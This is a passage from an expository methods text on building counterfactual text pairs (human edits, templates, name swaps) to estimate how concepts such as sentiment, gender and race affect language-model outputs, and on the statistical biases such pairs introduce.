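Suppose that one edited text in ten is this strange and that the strangeness lowers the model's score for each by 2 points. Without the effect of polish, additions would give an estimate of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and removals would give 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The bias formula covers this too, with strangeness as the off-target property. But nobody knows the penalty in advance. In a model trained on ordinary writing, strangeness might lower the score, raise it or have no effect, and the penalty might be small for most texts and huge for a few. In a set of 1,000 additions, one edited text that scores 50 points too low reduces the mean by 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. The median would hardly move, so a large gap between mean and median is a reason to read the most extreme pairs.

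### Random differences and measures without a sign

The biases above are systematic because the off-target differences have a nonzero average. Differences can also be random. Suppose the version with the concept is sometimes more polished and sometimes less, with an average difference of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. This adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to each pair's result. The noise averages out in the signed mean, which keeps the plus and minus signs. With 10,000 pairs, it typically shifts the estimate by only 0.004.

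Many studies report measures that ignore the sign, such as the average absolute change in the score, the distance between two sets of output probabilities, or the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the model's decision changes. Noise can't cancel in these measures, since a change in either direction counts as a change. If a concept has no effect at all and the noise follows a normal distribution, the average absolute change is

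$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{noise}| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.4, a concept that the model ignores completely therefore appears to move the score by 0.32. More pairs only make that figure more precise. Small effects suffer most. True effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 would appear as about 0.36, 0.47 and 0.81, so a concept with an effect of 0.2 looks almost the same as one with none.

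Flip rates have the same problem. If the scores of the originals follow a normal distribution around the decision threshold with a standard deviation of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 reverses about 12% of decisions even when the concept has no effect. Yang and colleagues measured how often answers flipped when they reworded descriptions of patients without changing the meaning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, whether each patient could manage at home. Its answer changed in about 6% of cases when the rewording altered 5% of the text, and in about 14% when it altered 60%. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the flip rate for rewording that changes as much of the text but keeps its meaning.

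Flip rates can also miss a real effect. Yang and colleagues changed the gender in biographies of professors and nurses. Making the person a woman lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would choose "professor" by about 0.5. But changing the gender flipped the model's choice only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did, because most biographies were too far from the decision threshold for a shift of that size to change the choice.

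Averaging the signed differences first and then dropping the sign, for example to compare the sizes of many effects, also inflates the estimate. This inflation does shrink as the number of pairs grows, but it can be considerable in small studies. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* gives the example of a study with only a 10% chance of detecting a small true effect. The absolute estimate is then on average about 1.4 times the true effect, and about 3.5 times if researchers look only at significant results.

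A study still needs unsigned measures alongside signed ones, because opposite effects on individual texts cancel in a signed mean but not in an unsigned measure.

Whether a flaw is random also depends on how the researcher made the pairs. An awkward phrase that appears in only one pair is random noise. But if the researcher writes one sentence and inserts a thousand names into it, an awkward phrase in that sentence appears in every pair, and adding more names will not average it out.

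### What more pairs cannot fix

For the editor with 80% additions, the table shows the 95% confidence interval when the estimate equals its expected value of 0.74 and the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of pairs | 95% confidence interval | Contains the true value, 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.35 to 1.13 | Yes |
| 400 | 0.64 to 0.84 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.72 to 0.76 | No |

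The interval reflects only the random variation between pairs. Beyond about 17 pairs, the bias is larger than the standard error, and adding more pairs mostly narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Survey researchers call this the Big Data Paradox: "the larger the data size, the surer we fool ourselves". *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examines two very large American surveys that overestimated Covid-19 vaccination in March 2021, one by 16 percentage points and the other by 9. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was wrong by 37 points on average, while one with 2,700 was wrong by 14. Language models make it easy to produce 25,000 pairs, so researchers face a similar temptation to trust an estimate because the dataset is large.

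Lin and colleagues used Reddit posts to compare the effects of two weight-loss drugs. To see how much bias missing information could cause, they masked the drugs, body weights and words like "gain" in the posts. One of their estimates kept its sign even after they allowed for that much bias, but its confidence interval included zero. More data would help that study, whereas the one with the polishing editor needs better pairs.

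### Wrong rankings of concepts and models

Researchers who accept that each estimate is biased can trust the ranking of concepts only if the flaws are similar for every concept. Suppose that concept A has a true effect of 0.5 and concept B has a true effect of 0.3. If half of the edits to A fail, its estimate drops to 0.25 and B appears to matter more. B also overtakes A if all of B's pairs are additions by the polishing editor, which raises B's estimate to 0.7. Even a bias of 0.4 shared by every concept can mislead someone who ranks effects by size, because a concept with a true effect of −0.4 then appears to have no effect.

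Comparisons between models can also mislead, even when every model is tested on the same pairs. The bias is a property of the pairs multiplied by a property of the model, so the same flawed pairs can be harmless for one model and badly misleading for another. Consider three models that rely on the concept equally but respond differently to polish. With additions only, the model from the first example gets an estimate of 0.9. A model that does not respond to polish gets the correct 0.5, and one whose output falls by 0.4 points per unit of polish gets 0.3. A developer who retrains the first model to stop responding to polish would see its estimate drop from 0.9 to 0.5, and might wrongly conclude that the training had weakened its response to the concept.

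In a real comparison of this kind, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions for which gender was irrelevant. An 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, and a 70-billion-parameter model in 7.4%. Harmless rewording changed 14.1% of the smaller model's answers and 6.0% of the larger one's. Subtracting these rates leaves 0.8 percentage points for gender in the smaller model, which could easily be chance, and 1.4 points in the larger one. Without the subtraction, the smaller model would look twice as sensitive to gender as the larger one.

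The table below gives the direction of the error for each flaw and a symptom that might reveal it. A symptom is only a reason to look more closely. For example, additions and removals can give different estimates even with perfect pairs, because the ATU and the ATT can differ.

| Flaw | Direction of the error | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Every edit makes the same off-target change | Upwards in additions and downwards in removals if the model rewards the change, the reverse if it penalises it; cancels with equal numbers of both | Additions and removals give different estimates |
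| The off-target change reverses with the concept | Upwards if the model rewards what accompanies the concept, downwards if it penalises it; balancing doesn't help | Additions and removals may agree, but versions with the concept are consistently longer, tidier or otherwise different |
| Edits fail to change the concept | Towards zero | Readers give both texts the same label; many differences are close to zero |
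| The effect depends on the off-target property | Either way; the estimate partly describes edited texts instead of originals | The estimate changes when the researcher groups pairs by that property |
| Edited texts are implausible | Unpredictable | Odd phrases, a few extreme scores, a mean far from the median |
| Off-target differences are random | None in the signed mean; upwards in absolute changes and distances, and usually in flip rates | Harmless rewording changes the output about as much |

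## Pairs edited by people

People understand what a text is about, so a human editor would be unlikely to describe folded clothes as "frustratingly square". Many researchers have therefore paid people to write counterfactuals, and later studies often treat the results as correct. But an editor who finds a quick way to make a change may use it repeatedly. If it also changes something besides the concept, or changes only part of the concept, the same error appears in many pairs.

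### From an edit goal to a checked pair

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB, the collection of edited restaurant reviews that the lobster example illustrates, from 2,299 real reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking website OpenTable. They gave an editor one review and one goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative, and asked for the review the diner would have written if only that aspect had been different. The aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unknown. To make an aspect unknown, the editor removes every sign of what the diner thought of it. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts.

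Five people then labelled the four aspects of each text, and five gave the whole text a star rating. A label counts if at least three of the five chose it. This majority label matched the editor's goal for 99% of the edits, so failed edits hardly matter in CEBaB.

The 99% applies only to the aspect that the editor was supposed to change. To keep the other three the same, Abraham and colleagues pair two texts only if they come from the same original and their labels differ in a single aspect, so an edit that makes both the waiter rude and the food bad can't count as a change of service. This rule yields 9,768 pairs, but other things can still differ within a pair. The food can go from superb to acceptable and keep the label "positive", and no aspect label covers the price, the location or the diner's overall verdict.

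Abraham and colleagues print eight randomly chosen pairs, and in two of them the edit changes more than the intended aspect. In one, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" becomes "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of five readers labelled the ambiance negative in the first text, and three labelled it unknown in the second, so the pair counts as a change of ambiance alone. But the edit also reverses the opinion of the whole visit, and the rating rises from 1 star to 5. Across the collection, changing the ambiance from negative to unknown raises the rating by only 0.91 stars on average. In the other pair, a remark that this is "a HOTEL restaurant" becomes a remark that it is "an extremely loud restaurant", which adds the noise but also removes the mention of the hotel. Both pairs passed every check, although eight pairs are too few to show how common such cases are.

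CEBaB contains two different edits for 176 combinations of review and editing goal. In most cases, the two edits received ratings no more than one star apart, but a one-star difference is comparable to the average effect of changing an aspect from negative to positive, which ranges from 0.72 to 1.84 stars. A single edit can therefore be a poor guide to a concept's effect on an individual review, even if such differences largely average out over hundreds of reviews.

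### What models learn from edited pairs

Much of the evidence about human edits comes from counterfactual data augmentation, in which developers add edited texts to a model's training data so that the model stops relying on unwanted cues. If every review of a horror film appears once with a negative verdict and once with a positive one, the word "horror" no longer predicts the verdict. These experiments are also relevant to measuring what models rely on, because a model trained on edited pairs learns whatever the editors systematically changed, whether or not it belongs to the concept they meant to change.

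For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) sampled 2,500 film reviews, half of them positive, and gave each to two editors. They asked the editors to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every edit, rejected about 2%, and kept one edit per review, chosen at random. Neither edit was acceptable for 60 reviews, which left 2,440 pairs.

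They also collected edits for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Editors changed either the premise or the hypothesis to produce each of the other two answers. Three other workers checked each result, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. *PairCFR* (2024), which tests a training method on the collection, reports 2,266 originals with four edits each.

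Kaushik and colleagues report how accurately several classifiers labelled original and edited film reviews. We can convert these accuracies into concept effects. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and half of the originals are positive. The effect of sentiment on its output is then

$$\text{effect} = \text{accuracy on originals} + \text{accuracy on edits} - 1$$

A classifier unaffected by the edits gives both texts in a pair the same label. It is right about exactly one of them, so its accuracies add up to 1 and the effect is 0. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for two classifiers, a linear one that weighs individual words and one built on BERT.

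| Classifier | Training texts | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits | Effect of sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 0.31 |
| Linear | 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 0.39 |
| Linear | 1,700 originals and their edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.71 |
| BERT | 1,700 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% | 0.70 |
| BERT | 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% | 0.76 |
| BERT | 1,700 originals and their edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 0.84 |

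Comparing the first classifier's average output on positive and negative originals, without any pairs, would have given an effect of 0.60 instead of 0.31. Part of the apparent effect of sentiment came from words like "horror" and "romantic", which the editors left in place.

The jump from 0.39 to 0.71 should be interpreted more cautiously. Replacing half of the training set with edits raised the linear classifier's accuracy on edited reviews by 33 percentage points. On unedited texts, it raised accuracy by only 5.8 points for Yelp reviews, 5.3 for tweets and 2.4 for Amazon reviews. The pairs therefore taught the classifier something about sentiment in general. But the test edits came from the same pool of workers as the training edits, so some of the 33-point gain probably came from learning how those workers write.

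### The case for human edits

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered an explanation for the gains. In their simplest model, the wording that expresses sentiment determines the label, and genre is related to that wording only through a common cause. A regression gives genre no weight if the wording is measured perfectly, but measurement error makes genre useful as a substitute. For example, if all coefficients and variances in the model are 1, including the variance of the measurement error, the weight on wording falls from 1 to 0.6 and the weight on genre rises from 0 to 0.2. Editing the wording while keeping the genre breaks the link between genre and label, so the weight on genre returns to zero even though the measurement is still imperfect.

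They tested a consequence of this idea by replacing parts of the training texts with random words. When they replaced the passages that people had identified as expressing the sentiment, a linear classifier lost about 11 points on film reviews and 29 on Yelp reviews. When they replaced everything else, it lost about 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp. The passages people identified evidently matter beyond film reviews. Human edits also made better training data than the automatic style transfer of the time. BERT scored 4.9 to 21.5 points higher on Amazon reviews when trained with the human edits.

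This is good evidence that editors change relevant words, which is necessary for estimating a concept effect. It doesn't show that they change all the relevant words, or that they do so in the varied ways ordinary writers would, and the results on natural language inference are less encouraging.

### Where the gains disappeared

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three sets of inference examples: 8,300 originals and edits from the collection by Kaushik and colleagues, 8,300 ordinary examples, and the 1,700 originals alone. When tested on the same task with texts from other sources, the model trained on the edited set did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on the ordinary set. The edited set was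 also less varied than the ordinary set, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200.

One test appends "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. On this test, models trained on the edited set did worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing association between negation and contradiction.

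Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a stronger association between negation and contradiction in the edited data than in the originals. Among examples with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis, a larger share were contradictions. They then tested models on examples that contain such a word but are not contradictions. Models trained on edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

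Joshi and He also examined what happens when editors change only some of the features that matter. In their example, an editor turns two children "eating" into two children "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have reversed the answer, but when only the verb is edited, the number occurs equally often with both labels, just as an irrelevant feature would. Training on such pairs therefore doesn't teach a model to use numbers. In a simplified linear model, Joshi and He prove that incomplete edits can be worse than none. Under their assumptions, this happens whenever the edited features carry less than about 77% of the total signal, measured by squared strength.

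Human edits gave similar results. After training on pairs in which editors had only inserted words, RoBERTa was 79.3% accurate on other insertions but only 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. Training it on the same number of ordinary examples instead gave 69.3% accuracy on the negation edits. Accuracy on new kinds of text rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit without enlarging the training set.

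Incomplete edits also distort the estimated effect of a concept. Suppose a model's score rises by 0.3 when a review's adjectives praise the food and by another 0.2 when its events suggest the food is good, such as the diner ordering a second helping. If editors change only the adjectives, the estimate will be 0.3 instead of 0.5. Readers may still agree that the edited review describes bad food, and the usual validation would then not reveal the error.

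### Researchers as editors

Some researchers do the editing themselves. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited test examples from ten datasets, most of which they had built. A contrast set contains small variations on one test example that usually change the correct answer. A model is consistent on a set if it gets the original and all the variations right. Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand.

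On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edits, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. Human accuracy hardly changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%, so the edits had not simply made the reviews confusing. On a reading test that requires arithmetic, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2.

Contrast sets need only a correct label for each text, so they can include edits that would distort an estimate of a concept's effect. In one review, the premise goes from "promising" to "perfect" and the gags go from "copious" to "hilarious". The label correctly changes from negative to positive, but "promising" was already praise. A researcher who used this pair to measure the effect of sentiment would be comparing mixed criticism with unusually strong enthusiasm. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) objects more broadly that even language researchers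 can produce artificial phrases that seldom occur in practice. For tasks like sentiment analysis, it recommends testing on real texts from another domain instead. That is a reasonable way to test accuracy, but it can't replace pairs for isolating one concept.

### What editors' habits do to an estimate

When people edited negative film reviews to make them positive, the words they inserted most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". Some also changed a stated rating, for example from 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10. A model that reacts mainly to such obvious signals will appear more sensitive to sentiment on these pairs than it is to the understated praise and criticism in ordinary reviews.

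The edited reviews collected by Kaushik and colleagues seem to have been more uniform than the originals. A linear classifier trained and tested on edits reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for one trained and tested on the same number of originals. BERT also distinguished edits from originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the inference data, it did little better than always choosing the more common answer, so the edits there were much harder to detect.

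**Negation.** Editors can quickly reverse a statement by adding "not". Suppose a model's score drops by 0.3 whenever a text contains "not", whatever the text means. If editors add the word in half of the edits that make a text negative, the apparent effect of sentiment grows by 0.15. If they delete it in half of the edits that make a text positive, the apparent effect in that direction also grows by 0.15, so balancing the two directions doesn't remove the bias.

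*Competency Problems* (2021) gives a way to look for such words. It defines edit sensitivity as the probability that the label changed, given that a particular feature occurs in the edited text. If editors change features independently, one way to get unbiased data is to make this probability one half for every feature. A word like "not" fails this test if nearly every edited text containing it has a new label. The independence assumption is unrealistic for human edits, as the paper points out, so the test can flag suspicious words but can't show that a collection is unbiased.

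**Deletion.** An editor can remove an opinion instead of reversing it. CEBaB's editors did both on request, so the dataset shows how much the choice matters. The table compares the reversal effects given earlier for Abraham and colleagues' BERT classifier with the effects of deletion, all in predicted stars.

| Aspect | Negative to positive | Negative to unknown | Positive to unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
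| Food | 1.90 | 1.00 | −0.82 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.79 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.44 | −0.23 |

Deleting criticism has 53% to 63% of the effect of replacing it with praise, while deleting praise has only 31% to 43% of the effect of replacing it with criticism. These averages come from partly different reviews, but the gap is large enough to matter. If a study's editors sometimes delete and sometimes reverse, the estimated effect will fall between those of deletion and reversal, and the estimates for the two directions will differ even if the editors delete equally often in both.

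Deletion can also exaggerate an effect. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, studied edits that turn sexist posts into harmless ones and found that people often deleted the gender words. A detector that flags any mention of women as sexist would give such an edited post a lower score, and so would appear to recognise sexism. Testing whether it does requires an edited post that still mentions women but isn't sexist.

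**Personal choice of wording.** The two people who edited each film review seldom changed the same words. Kaushik and colleagues found that, on average, both editors changed 25.5% of the positions that either changed. This overlap fell from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words or word parts to 16.2% for the longest. A long review can be reversed in many ways, so a single edit is only one version of a compound treatment. If a few people make most of the edits, their style could therefore affect the estimate. Abraham and colleagues trained a model to identify which of ten editors wrote a text. It was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the editors' styles were only faintly recognisable. The test does not detect habits that all the editors share.

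### Edits by people and by machines

Sen and colleagues compared human edits with those of three language models from 2023 or earlier. ChatGPT changed more of each text than people did, with an average of 11.6 words or word parts compared with 2.4 in the sexism posts, and 14.5 compared with 6.7 in the hate-speech posts. The two smaller models, Polyjuice and Flan-T5, made short edits that often failed to change the label. One replaced "more" with "less" in a claim that men are more willing to take risks than women, which is still a generalisation about the sexes. Two of the researchers checked samples of 100 edits and found that ChatGPT had failed to change the label in 14% of the sexism cases and 42% of the hate-speech cases.

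Detectors trained on human edits did best on hate speech from new sources, while those trained on a mixture of human and machine edits did best on sexism. The comparison somewhat favoured human edits, because earlier researchers had already removed the invalid ones, whereas Sen and colleagues deliberately left the machine edits unchecked. The results are weak evidence about current language models, but they show that an edit can be too small or too large, and that checking the label catches only edits that are too small.

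Pairs that work well as training data don't necessarily work well for measurement. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, and used a language model to generate looser ones. In some settings, training on these looser edits produced better sentiment classifiers than training on human edits. But because loose edits are freer to vary, they can also change things besides sentiment, which would make a concept effect computed from them harder to interpret.

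### Starting from noisy edits

Human edits are expensive, so some researchers let a model decide what to edit and try to reduce its errors over several rounds. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022) found that the benefit of one round depends on how often the model picks the wrong passage, and suggested repeating the process. Plyler and Chi (2025) did so in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*. They train a selector, a network that picks the passage on which to base a prediction, and rewrite that passage in every original to fit the opposite label. They then train a new selector on both the originals and the edits, and use it to edit the originals again.

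A review might read, "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." The label concerns the smell, but taste and smell usually go together, so the selector sometimes picks the second sentence. If the rewrite makes the taste terrible, the edited review carries a negative label for smell although the beer still smells great. If the rewrite instead says "It smells terrible", the review contradicts itself, but it does less damage because it doesn't link the label to taste.

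Plyler and Chi's equations show that repetition helps when the first selector is reasonably accurate but can entrench its errors when it isn't. Suppose the sentence about smell agrees with the label in 90% of the originals and the sentence about taste in 85%. If the first selector is wrong 27% of the time, these figures become about 79% and 59% in the combined data. The gap is wider, so the next selector will make fewer mistakes. If the first selector is wrong 60% of the time, the figures become 66% and 71%, and the next selector will tend to choose taste because it is now the better cue.

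On eight datasets, six of them written by people, the final selectors agreed more closely with human annotators than those of competing methods. This makes the approach promising for training, but it doesn't show that the edits are suitable for measurement. For example, a review that calls the same smell both great and terrible is useful in Plyler and Chi's training data but would be a poor counterfactual.

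### Choices that reduce the errors

Instructions can rule out the most damaging shortcuts. An editor told only to "make the food negative" could delete the praise, insert "not", or change the verdict on the whole evening. A better instruction would tell editors to write an explicit negative opinion of the food, about as strong as the original praise, and not to reverse a sentence by adding or removing "not" alone. It should also list what must stay, including details outside the labelled aspects. Kaushik and colleagues revised their instructions after pilot tests. If editors share a habit, discovering it in a pilot wastes the least work.

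Editors may also need ideas. *CORE* (2022) showed them sentences retrieved from other texts and asked them to borrow useful words or phrases without copying a whole sentence. The editors then relied less on negation and antonyms. Gardner and colleagues recommend listing the relevant phenomena before editing and recording which one each edit targets. For restaurant reviews, the list might include adjectives, reported events and comparisons with other restaurants. Researchers can then report a separate effect for each phenomenon and see whether the overall figure depends on one of them.

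With two or more editors per text, researchers can estimate how much the result depends on the wording. Suppose a budget allows 1,000 edits. If reviews vary a lot, assigning two editors to each of 500 reviews gives a less precise average than editing 1,000 different reviews once, but it separates differences between editors from differences between reviews. A compromise is to assign one editor to most reviews and two to a random subset. Assigning reviews to editors at random, with a cap on the number per person, keeps one style from dominating.

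If people make equal numbers of edits in each direction, off-target changes that every edit makes, such as tidier prose, cancel out as long as they are equal in both directions. Editing in both directions isn't always possible. In the sexism data that Sen and colleagues used, editors only turned sexist posts into harmless ones, so the pairs can't show how a detector would respond if someone made a harmless post sexist.

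Another option is to have people edit both versions. For example, one editor adds praise for the food to a review that doesn't mention it, and another adds criticism of the food to the same review. CEBaB contains pairs of edits from the same original, and comparing them removes any difference due merely to editing. It does not remove differences in how editors praise and criticise, such as writing "amazing" for good food but "not good" for bad food.

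## Pairs made from templates and word swaps

When people write or edit the texts, their shared habits end up in the pairs. Researchers can avoid this by having a program make every change the same way. The program can fill the slot in a template, such as "The ___ president gave a speech". It can also use a list of word pairs, such as he/she and father/mother, to replace each listed word in existing texts with its partner. In a name swap, it replaces only a person's name, for example at the top of a CV.

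All of these procedures leave the rest of the wording exactly as it was, so it is tempting to think that only the concept can have changed. To see why that doesn't follow, we can split the model's output into three parts:

$$f(t, w) = g(t) + h(w) + r(t, w)$$

Here $t$ is the template and $w$ is the inserted word. $g(t)$ is what the template contributes whatever fills the slot, $h(w)$ is what the word contributes in any template, and $r(t, w)$ is what only the combination contributes. Subtracting the outputs for two words gives

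$$f(t, w') - f(t, w) = \big[h(w') - h(w)\big] + \big[r(t, w') - r(t, w)\big]$$

The fixed wording cancels only $g(t)$. The difference in $h$ covers everything the model associates with the two words, not just the concept. The difference in $r$ depends on how well each word fits the sentence, so it varies across templates.

### Sentences that mention being White

Linguists call an expression "marked" if it spells out something that people would otherwise take for granted. American writers treat White as the default, which is why "White president" sounds odd. Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that such phrases explain the apparent bias against White people in their sentiment experiments.

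They used three collections of templates. The first contains positive, neutral and negative sentences, such as a remark about "a splendid show" of a group's heritage. The second contains neutral descriptions of occupations, taken from Wikipedia, with a race added, as in "a Black cartoonist". The third contains short statements that describe a person positively, neutrally or negatively. A program filled the slots with words for six groups: American Indian, Asian, African American, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White.

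The researchers trained eleven models to label sentences as negative, neutral or positive. The models came from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families and had between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each group, the researchers computed a model's false positive rate, the share of positive and neutral sentences it wrongly labelled negative. A group's gap is its rate minus the average rate of all six groups.

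In the first collection, most models had a gap clearly above zero for White people. All eleven models also wrongly labelled sentences about White people as positive less often than average. The difference between the highest and lowest group gaps in wrongly negative labels, averaged over the three collections, ranged from 20.7 percentage points for Llama 2 13B to 2.0 points for Llama 3 8B. The White group often had the highest or lowest gap. Llama 3 8B was also the most accurate model on the first collection, so its small difference may partly reflect fewer errors overall.

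Four of the models showed a similar pattern when the researchers just asked them for the sentiment, so the extra training was probably not the cause. Kohankhaki and colleagues offer markedness as a hypothesis. On this account, phrases like "White cartoonist" were rare in the training data, and the models make more mistakes on unfamiliar sentences. There were earlier hints of this, such as GPT-3 producing less positive text about people described as White than about other groups. Its developers suggested that text with no stated race better reflects how the model treats White people.

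The hypothesis is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. Several models also had higher error rates on sentences about African Americans, whose race writers tend to mention, so unfamiliar phrasing can't be the whole explanation. Because every filled template names a race, the results can't show how the models treat sentences that don't mention race.

Because each gap is measured against the average of all six groups, such an artefact also affects the other groups' gaps. If markedness adds 6 percentage points to the error rate for White people, the average rises by 1 point. The White gap then grows by 5 points and each of the other gaps shrinks by 1, so the model looks a little fairer to those five groups than it is.

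An unmarked condition, in which the slot stays empty, helps separate these possibilities. Suppose a model gives "The president gave a speech" a 0.60 probability of being positive, the version with "Black" 0.55 and the version with "White" 0.50. Comparing the two filled versions suggests a bias against White people. But if the model treats an unspecified president as White, the relevant comparison is 0.60 with 0.55, which suggests a bias against Black people. The unmarked sentence is also shorter, though, and doesn't mention race. Adding a version with an unrelated adjective, such as "tall", would show how much of the drop comes from having any adjective.

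Kohankhaki and colleagues would prefer to use texts whose authors or subjects have a recorded group membership, rather than insert race words. This removes the odd phrases, but it also gives up the pairs, which control for everything else that differs between groups of texts.

### The same question in different words

*Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) tested whether similar sentences give the same result. The researchers reworded templates from earlier studies without changing their essential meaning, for example by changing the tense, switching from active to passive or replacing a word with a synonym. All their experiments used models based on RoBERTa.

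For sentiment, they reworded seven templates in 40 ways and tested each version for a difference between sentences about men and women. The conclusion changed in 13 of the 40, but 12 of those changes were between a significant difference and an insignificant one, which can happen even if the size of the effect has barely moved. Only one version reversed the direction of the difference.

Other tasks gave more striking results. In one test, the model fills in a missing word in sentences like "He is brave", and a score measures whether it associates each trait more with men or with women. The score corrects for the model's general preference for male or female words. The table gives the percentage of traits the model associated more with men.

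| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "… is …" | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "… was …" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "… can be described as …" | 6.1% | 2.7% |

A researcher who used only the first row would conclude that the model associates most traits with women, while the past tense would lead to the opposite conclusion. But the percentages for positive and negative traits rise and fall together across the three rows, and never differ by more than 5 percentage points. The verb seems to shift the model towards men or women regardless of the trait. Comparing the two columns within each template would give a much more consistent measure of whether the model associates better traits with men than with women.

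Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, also looked at rankings of models. One test uses sentences about two people, such as an engineer and a client, followed by a pronoun. A model counts as biased on a sentence if it links "he" to one person and "she" to the other. In the original test, a model based on SpanBERT appeared less biased than a small question-answering model called UnifiedQA. When the researchers added a harmless detail about the second person, such as having just returned from the beach, the order reversed.

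In their other test, a model should answer "neutral" when asked whether a sentence about a doctor buying a bagel implies that a man bought it. The test contains about two million sentence pairs, all from one template. Negating the verb in both sentences leaves the correct answer unchanged, but it cut one model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40. The researchers also drew 100 random subsets, each with a tenth of the original occupations. The scores of three models overlapped so much that their order often depended on which occupations were included.

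These models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to a change of tense, but the tests still show that two million pairs can amount to one observation of a template. Kohankhaki and colleagues recount that Blodgett and colleagues (2021) found other faults in four widely used sets of sentences for testing stereotypes: unclear definitions, logical failures and wording made unnatural by markedness. That inventory doesn't measure how the faults affect the results.

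### What a name reveals besides race

A name can signal race without an unnatural phrase like "White cartoonist", because CVs normally include names. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from the names, but later surveys of how people perceive names make this less certain.

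*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) used birth records from New York State to find names that differ in class but not in race. About 92% of the boys named DaQuan and 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

As an invented example, suppose a hiring model's score, in log-odds, rises linearly by 0.5 as the share of college-educated mothers behind a name goes from 0 to 100%, and falls by 0.10 if the model infers that the applicant is Black. DaQuan's share is 44 points lower than Jabari's, which lowers the score by 0.22. Compared with a White name that has the same share as Jabari, Jabari scores 0.10 lower and DaQuan scores 0.32 lower. An audit that used only DaQuan would report a race effect of 0.32, but more than two thirds of it would come from the class signal.

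In a real audit, the researcher sees only the two differences, 0.10 and 0.32, and has to infer the effects of race and class from them. Attributing 0.22 to class assumes the model recognises both names as Black equally often. Gaddis asked 7,881 people what race they associated with various names. Respondents identified 91.8% of Black names as Black when the names came from the quarter with the least educated mothers, but only 59.5% when they came from the quarter with the most educated. If the model recognised Jabari as Black 60% of the time, the full race effect would be 0.10 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17, leaving about 0.15 for class.

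Researchers who choose names only because people readily recognise them as Black will tend to choose names that also suggest a less educated family. Adding a surname common among Black Americans helps somewhat. Recognition of Black first names rose from 75.0% to 82.5% with such a surname, and fell to 66.5% with a typically White one.

In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) collected judgements of 1,000 full names from 11,530 people. On average, respondents expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes than people with White names. Stating that someone had a high school diploma or a degree from a public university did not remove the difference in perceived class. Stating that they had a degree from an elite private university made it much smaller, though still detectable. The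 surveys may exaggerate how much names affect perceived class, because they ask people to think about class, which an employer reading a CV might not do.

Whether a name's class signal is an error depends on the estimand, as with other unstated associations. Crabtree and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants to estimate the effect of race apart from class needs names with similar class signals, and must also assume that perceived race doesn't cause perceived class.

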